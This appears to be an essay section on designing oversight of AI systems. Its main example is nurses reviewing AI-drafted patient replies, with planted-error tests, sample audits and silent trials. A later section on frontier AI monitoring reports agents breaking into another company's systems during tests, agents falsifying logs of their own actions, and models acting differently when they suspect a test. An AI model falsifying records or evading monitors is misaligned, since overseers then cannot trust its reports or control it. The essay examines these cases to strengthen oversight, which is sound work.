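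The first part of this argument has held up fairly well. Biro's physicians and Anthropic's testers also caught few errors, though they worked in very different settings from Green's government officials. Green's evidence is a reason to doubt that review makes a bad system safe, but it doesn't show that review is useless, since reviewers still catch some errors.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The public would get to review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This would take more work than requiring a signature, and would probably be excessive for a program that sorts incoming mail. It is easier to defend for decisions about prison, benefits or medical care, where a wrong assumption about the reviewers could do serious harm.

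Much of the disagreement is about whether a given group of professionals catches enough of a given system's errors under normal working conditions. Neither the FDA's exemption nor California's AB 3030 requires anyone to measure that. A clinic could qualify for the California exemption whether its nurses catch 90% of errors or 10%, and in either case its patients would receive messages without a notice.

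## Where should monitoring sit?

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists four places to monitor an AI system: its hardware, the prompts it receives, its internal computations and its outputs. When nurses at a clinic check the system's drafts, all four places come before their check. A monitor in any of them might find wrong drafts, but it couldn't show whether the nurses catch 90% of the errors or 10%.

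### Five positions

Someone overseeing the hospital's AI-written replies could monitor the drafts, the nurses' decisions, the delivered replies or the patients' later health, or could ask patients directly.

| Position | Catches | Misses | Main cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's draft | Errors before the nurse sees them | Mistakes the nurse adds; errors the checker can't recognise | Handling false alarms | The hospital; the application builder; the model provider, if its contract lets it read drafts |
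| The nurse's decision | Corrections, needless rewrites and hurried approvals | Errors nobody noticed, unless the hospital plants some | Saving both versions; planting errors | The hospital, ideally with an outsider who sets the tests |
| The delivered reply | Errors that got past the nurse or that the nurse added | Errors the nurse corrected | Experts' time | A quality team; an outside auditor |
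| The outcome | Harm that no reader would have predicted from the text | Harm that luck or treatment prevented; often, the cause | Long follow-up and linked records | The hospital; a regulator; researchers |
| A direct channel from patients | Facts only the patient knows, such as having stopped a drug | Errors patients don't recognise or report | Staff to read and answer | The hospital; a patients' organisation; a regulator |

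Software can check all 100,000 drafts, but errors are rare, so most of its alarms will be false. If an AI checker flags 80% of the 2,000 wrong drafts and 5% of the sound ones, it raises 6,500 flags, of which only 1,600 are right. If nurses read only the flagged drafts, they would read 93.5% fewer, but the 400 wrong drafts without a flag would go straight to patients. Nurses would then have to catch 75% of the errors in the flagged drafts, up from 60%, to keep the number of wrong replies at 800. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, warns that a favourable grade can create false reassurance in this way.

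Records of the nurses' decisions are easy to collect and to overinterpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its work. This is true over a long period, but at an error rate of 2%, about 13% of batches of 100 drafts contain no errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change the result.

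Outcomes can reveal a harmful reply that every reader thought was fine. But outcomes arrive late, and an overseer has to account for the effects of treatment.

Patients can report things that nobody in the hospital knows, but complaints are a poor way to find a fault that affects many people. In a symposium transcript from ACUS (2020), a US agency that studies how other agencies make decisions, a speaker recalls the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's conclusion that individual appeals are "extremely ineffective" against systematic error. An appeal usually corrects one case. The hospital could learn more from patients by sorting their complaints by type of error, and by asking a random 500 patients whether the reply they received was right instead of waiting for the few who complain.

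### Two hundred planted errors

Under the counting model, the nurses' 1,200 corrections could mean either that the AI made 2,000 errors and nurses caught 60%, or that it made 6,000 and they caught 20%. The hospital can find out which by planting errors and counting how many the nurses catch.

Suppose a quality team takes 200 sound drafts over the year, puts a realistic mistake in each and mixes them with the nurses' ordinary work. The nurses catch 120, so the estimated catch rate is 60%. The 95% margin of error is about

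1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068,

or 7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. If it were 20%, the nurses would have caught about 40 of the planted errors, and 120 would be practically impossible.

The hospital can now estimate how many errors the AI made by dividing the real corrections by the catch rate, which gives 1,200 / 0.6 = 2,000, with a range from about 1,800 to 2,260. Between 600 and 1,060 of these errors reached patients. The team first has to remove needless rewrites from the 1,200, and the estimate holds only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

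The mix of planted errors also affects the estimate. In the earlier retraining example, nurses caught 90% of wrong doses but only 30% of missing safety warnings. A team that planted 100 of each would expect the nurses to catch 120 of the 200, or 60%. If it planted only wrong doses, it would measure a catch rate of 90% and conclude that the AI had made about 1,330 errors, a third fewer than it actually made.

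No planted error may reach a patient. When a nurse approves an altered draft, the software must block it, point out the error and show the nurse the original for a normal review. The team should not plant errors in urgent messages, since even a short delay could do harm. Each altered draft also needs a hidden label, so that nobody later counts the planted error as the AI's mistake or trains a model on the draft.

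### Lessons from airport baggage screening

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The target rate was 2.9% of bags. When screeners pressed a button to report a suspicious item, they learned immediately whether it was a test. If it was, they inspected the bag's X-ray again without the added item.

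The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real ability, though it comes from one airport.

But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. A catch rate from planted errors is therefore probably too high, and is more useful for comparing this year with last year than as an exact figure. In the hospital, if nurses caught 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the AI's own, the AI would have made 3,000 errors rather than the estimated 2,000.

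One reason for the gap may be that some projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and 34% had a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the system added the item to a bag and 65% when it added the item to loose objects in a tray. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. A hospital that planted only tenfold overdoses would have the same problem. It could make better tests by copying errors from past complaints and corrections into new drafts.

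Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests each person needs. About 100 were enough for a rough comparison of screeners when the average score was below 90%. Scores that can affect someone's job, such as by leading to compulsory retraining, must be more reliable, and that took 214 tests on average. The hospital's 200 planted errors are far too few to score each nurse reliably. If 10 nurses saw 20 each, a nurse who caught 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. The hospital should use the result to judge its process rather than individual nurses, which would also make the tests less like surveillance.

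Over the four years, the airport's average score rose and the tests became worse at distinguishing between screeners. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Planted errors can show when people tire as well as how often they miss things, provided the results aren't averaged over the whole year. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate began to drop after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

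Screeners who see only false threats may also assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it added nothing. A nurse could likewise assume that an approved draft is correct because the software didn't stop it, when that means only that nobody had planted an error in it.

### Re-reading accepted drafts

The quality team can plant only the errors it has thought of. A random sample of accepted drafts contains the AI's own errors, including kinds nobody expected. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 8 errors if 800 wrong drafts got through, and about 49 if 4,800 did. Checking the sample can therefore distinguish the two explanations without planted errors.

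Checking a sample of accepted drafts is less precise than planting errors, though. Finding 8 errors in 1,000 drafts is compatible with a total of about 340 to 1,560 errors among all the accepted drafts. Combined with the 1,200 corrections, that puts the catch rate between 44% and 78%. The team would have to read about 4,000 drafts to nearly match the precision of 200 planted errors.

The best reason to use both methods is that each can expose a fault in the other. If the planted errors were too easy to spot and nurses caught only 40% of the real ones, 1,800 wrong drafts would get through. The sample would then contain about 18 errors instead of 8, and the team would know that it needed to improve its tests.

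The people who re-read the drafts will miss some errors too, and will miss more if they know a nurse has already approved the text. They should read a mixture of accepted drafts, corrected drafts and drafts with planted errors, without knowing which is which. To find omissions, they could read the patient's message and record first, write down what a safe reply must contain, and then open the draft. If they catch 80% of the planted errors, the team can use that rate to adjust its count of real errors.

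Two studies of people checking AI agents suggest that giving reviewers more information won't be enough to help them catch more errors. Wang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no warning, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed those defects. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A hospital should therefore judge a new review screen by the errors people catch with it rather than by how confident they feel.

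None of this needs a large staff. If nurses spend 2 minutes on each draft, their reviewing takes about 3,300 hours a year. If it takes 10 minutes to plant an error and 5 minutes to re-read a draft carefully, 200 planted errors and a sample of 1,000 drafts would take about 117 hours, or 3.5% of that time. A small clinic would find this harder because it needs just as many tests to reach the same precision, even though it has fewer drafts. Ten clinics that use the same tool in the same way could pool their results.

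### Paired records and identifiers

All these methods depend on a paired record, which holds each item as it was before and after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more detailed version for AI companies. This record would include whether anyone reviewed an AI's output and how much AI helped with the review. It would also list any defects found, their severity, and whether people found them during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. In the hospital, the same fields would show how many errors surfaced after a nurse had approved the draft.

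A paired record shows that a nurse changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" but not which dose was right. Someone still has to read a sample of the edits and sort them into corrections, changes of style and new mistakes. This sorting also gives the rate of needless rewrites, which planted errors can't measure.

Patients may reasonably object to a hospital keeping more text about them. The hospital can limit the extra text by storing only one copy when a nurse sends a draft unchanged. It can also keep the text on its own computers and give suppliers only totals.

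An identifier, such as a random number attached to each draft, lets an investigator connect the draft with the records the AI opened, the nurse's decision, the final reply and any complaint. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested five language models on clinical tasks, giving them tools that retrieve patient data. In each trial, a shared identifier linked the model's tool calls to its final answer. In some trials, the model retrieved protected data but its answer contained no trace of them, so an overseer who read only the answer would have seen no privacy problem.

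The identifier has to stay attached at every step, but it is lost when somebody copies a reply into an ordinary e-mail. It also creates a privacy risk if it contains a patient number or if outsiders can look it up.

### Running the AI without acting on it

A hospital can run the AI silently to measure its error rate before any nurse sees a draft. *STEP* (2026) describes software for silent trials in pathology, which run a fixed version of the AI on live cases in the setting where the hospital plans to use it. The paper cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

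In a silent trial of the reply system, nurses would write 1,000 replies themselves while the AI drafted its own without showing them to the nurses, and experts would grade the AI's drafts. If the experts found 20 errors, the error rate would be between about 1.2% and 3.1%, which rules out 6%. The trial would also reveal practical faults, such as a missing feed of test results. It couldn't measure how often nurses catch errors, because they wouldn't read the drafts. It also wouldn't save the hospital any time while it ran.

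In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital first made their usual decisions about patients awaiting surgery. Only then could they question a chatbot and note whether it agreed with what they and the supervising physician had decided. This order protects patients from wrong advice and preserves the clinicians' unaided judgement, which an ordinary approval doesn't record. But the chatbot's agreement with clinicians is weaker evidence than an expert's grade of its answers.

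Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by its researchers found huge variations in how teams run these trials and what they measure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited release after a silent period, with fixed criteria for stopping. For example, the hospital might begin with 2,000 drafts and stop if two wrong doses get past the nurses.

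### Random review that changed nothing

The strongest evidence against relying on random review comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes about veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had a team of full-time attorneys review them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed cases in a set of nearly 600,000 and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to court or how often the court reversed the decision or sent it back.

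This result is convincing because the cases were selected at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The likely explanation is that the attorneys defined error too leniently. The Board told Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all passed decisions were wrong. Still, the team passed many decisions that the court would not.

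The Board had a reason to prefer a lenient definition, because every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames, who worked on both studies, had led the review team.

Similar problems remained years later. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the US government's audit office, describes monthly random samples of about 300 cases, enough to estimate the accuracy rate to within 5 percentage points. But the reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, judges could ignore their findings, and the Board didn't monitor whether anyone corrected the errors. The court was sending back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board hadn't explained its reasons adequately. A larger sample would have made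 the accuracy rate more precise, but the rate would still have counted only "undebatable" errors.

Random samples may still be useful for measurement, but the study shows that they won't improve anything if reviewers overlook the errors that matter or nobody has to act on what they find. A hospital could avoid the first problem by planting errors in its quality team's sample, including kinds that have led to upheld complaints. It could avoid the second by requiring a written response to each serious error.

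It also matters who calculates the figure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose avoiding conflicts of interest by having outsiders examine both an AI system's results and the process that produced them. They have tried their method on only two systems, so there is little evidence yet that it prevents harm. An outside auditor also needs access that the organisation may not want to give.

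### Monitors have intermediaries too

When a monitor raises an alarm, other software and people may filter, summarise or dismiss it before anyone decides what to do. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its agents' work a week. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people review about 50, or one in 2,000.

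This could be a sensible use of people's time if nearly all the flags are false alarms and the filters keep the serious ones. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages. Anthropic also says it sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they now discard more real problems.

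A weak late stage can waste the work of a good monitor. Suppose monitors cover 95% of agents' activity and flag 80% of the harmful actions they cover. The filters keep half of those flags, and human reviewers recognise 60% of the real problems that reach them. The chance that a person recognises a harmful action is then

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.23.

A company that tested only the monitor would report a catch rate of 80%, when the whole process catches 23%.

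Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole process by planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. One such flaw could be a code change with a hidden way in for attackers. They work at Apollo Research, which has run tests like this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, so they have some stake in the idea. They found no public test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. They also warn that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the real catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

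Coverage figures can mislead as well. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running during the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In roughly 7% of the records they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the log of their own actions, so a paired record is reliable only if the AI it describes can't edit it.

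Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee found that the monitors missed every call to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps in monitoring, but METR's account doesn't mention testing what happened after the monitors flagged something.

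These assessments can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigation grew from two planned days on site to six, and the AI used for the analysis cost about $400,000. Companies also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and narrow rights to redact reports. To protect patient data, a hospital could similarly have an auditor read replies on the hospital's computers and take away only the totals.

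Sharing more alarms with more people isn't always safer, because reviewers can fall behind. At 50 reviews a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency. Even a prompt response can be too slow for an AI agent. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

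### Choosing positions by the harm

Where monitoring should sit depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, how severe it is and how long it takes to appear. A workable rule is to place at least one check early enough that someone can still prevent or reverse the harm, to test that check more rigorously for more severe harms, and to keep the records for longer than the harm takes to appear.

| Harm | Example | Where to look first | What to add |
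|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, immediate and hard to undo | An agent deletes a live database | The AI's command, before it runs | Planted commands; a block that lasts until someone decides |
| Severe and delayed | An AI and a radiologist both miss a tumour | The radiologist's decision | Independent second readings of a random sample; records kept for years; later diagnoses |
| Mild, quick to appear and easy to undo | A platform removes a harmless photo | What users receive, through appeals | A random sample, including harmful posts left up |
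| Small for each person but widespread and delayed | A recruitment tool slightly underrates people with career breaks | Results for each group of applicants | A silent trial before use; second readings of rejected applications |

The right monitoring method depends on how severe an error could be, because sampling can't reliably rule out very rare errors. If reviewers read 3,000 accepted drafts and find no dangerous mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contains one. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 drafts, three times as many as the hospital handles in a year. If one such mistake could kill a patient, the hospital has to plant similar errors in drafts and see whether nurses catch them.

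The hospital needs to monitor its drafts at several points because their errors differ. It can learn about a wrong clinic address from complaints and send a correction the same day. To catch a wrong dose, it needs a check before the reply goes out, and it needs to test that check regularly with planted errors. A draft that misses a symptom of cancer may look harmless to the nurse, the quality team and the patient, so the hospital also has to keep the draft until a diagnosis could reveal the mistake.
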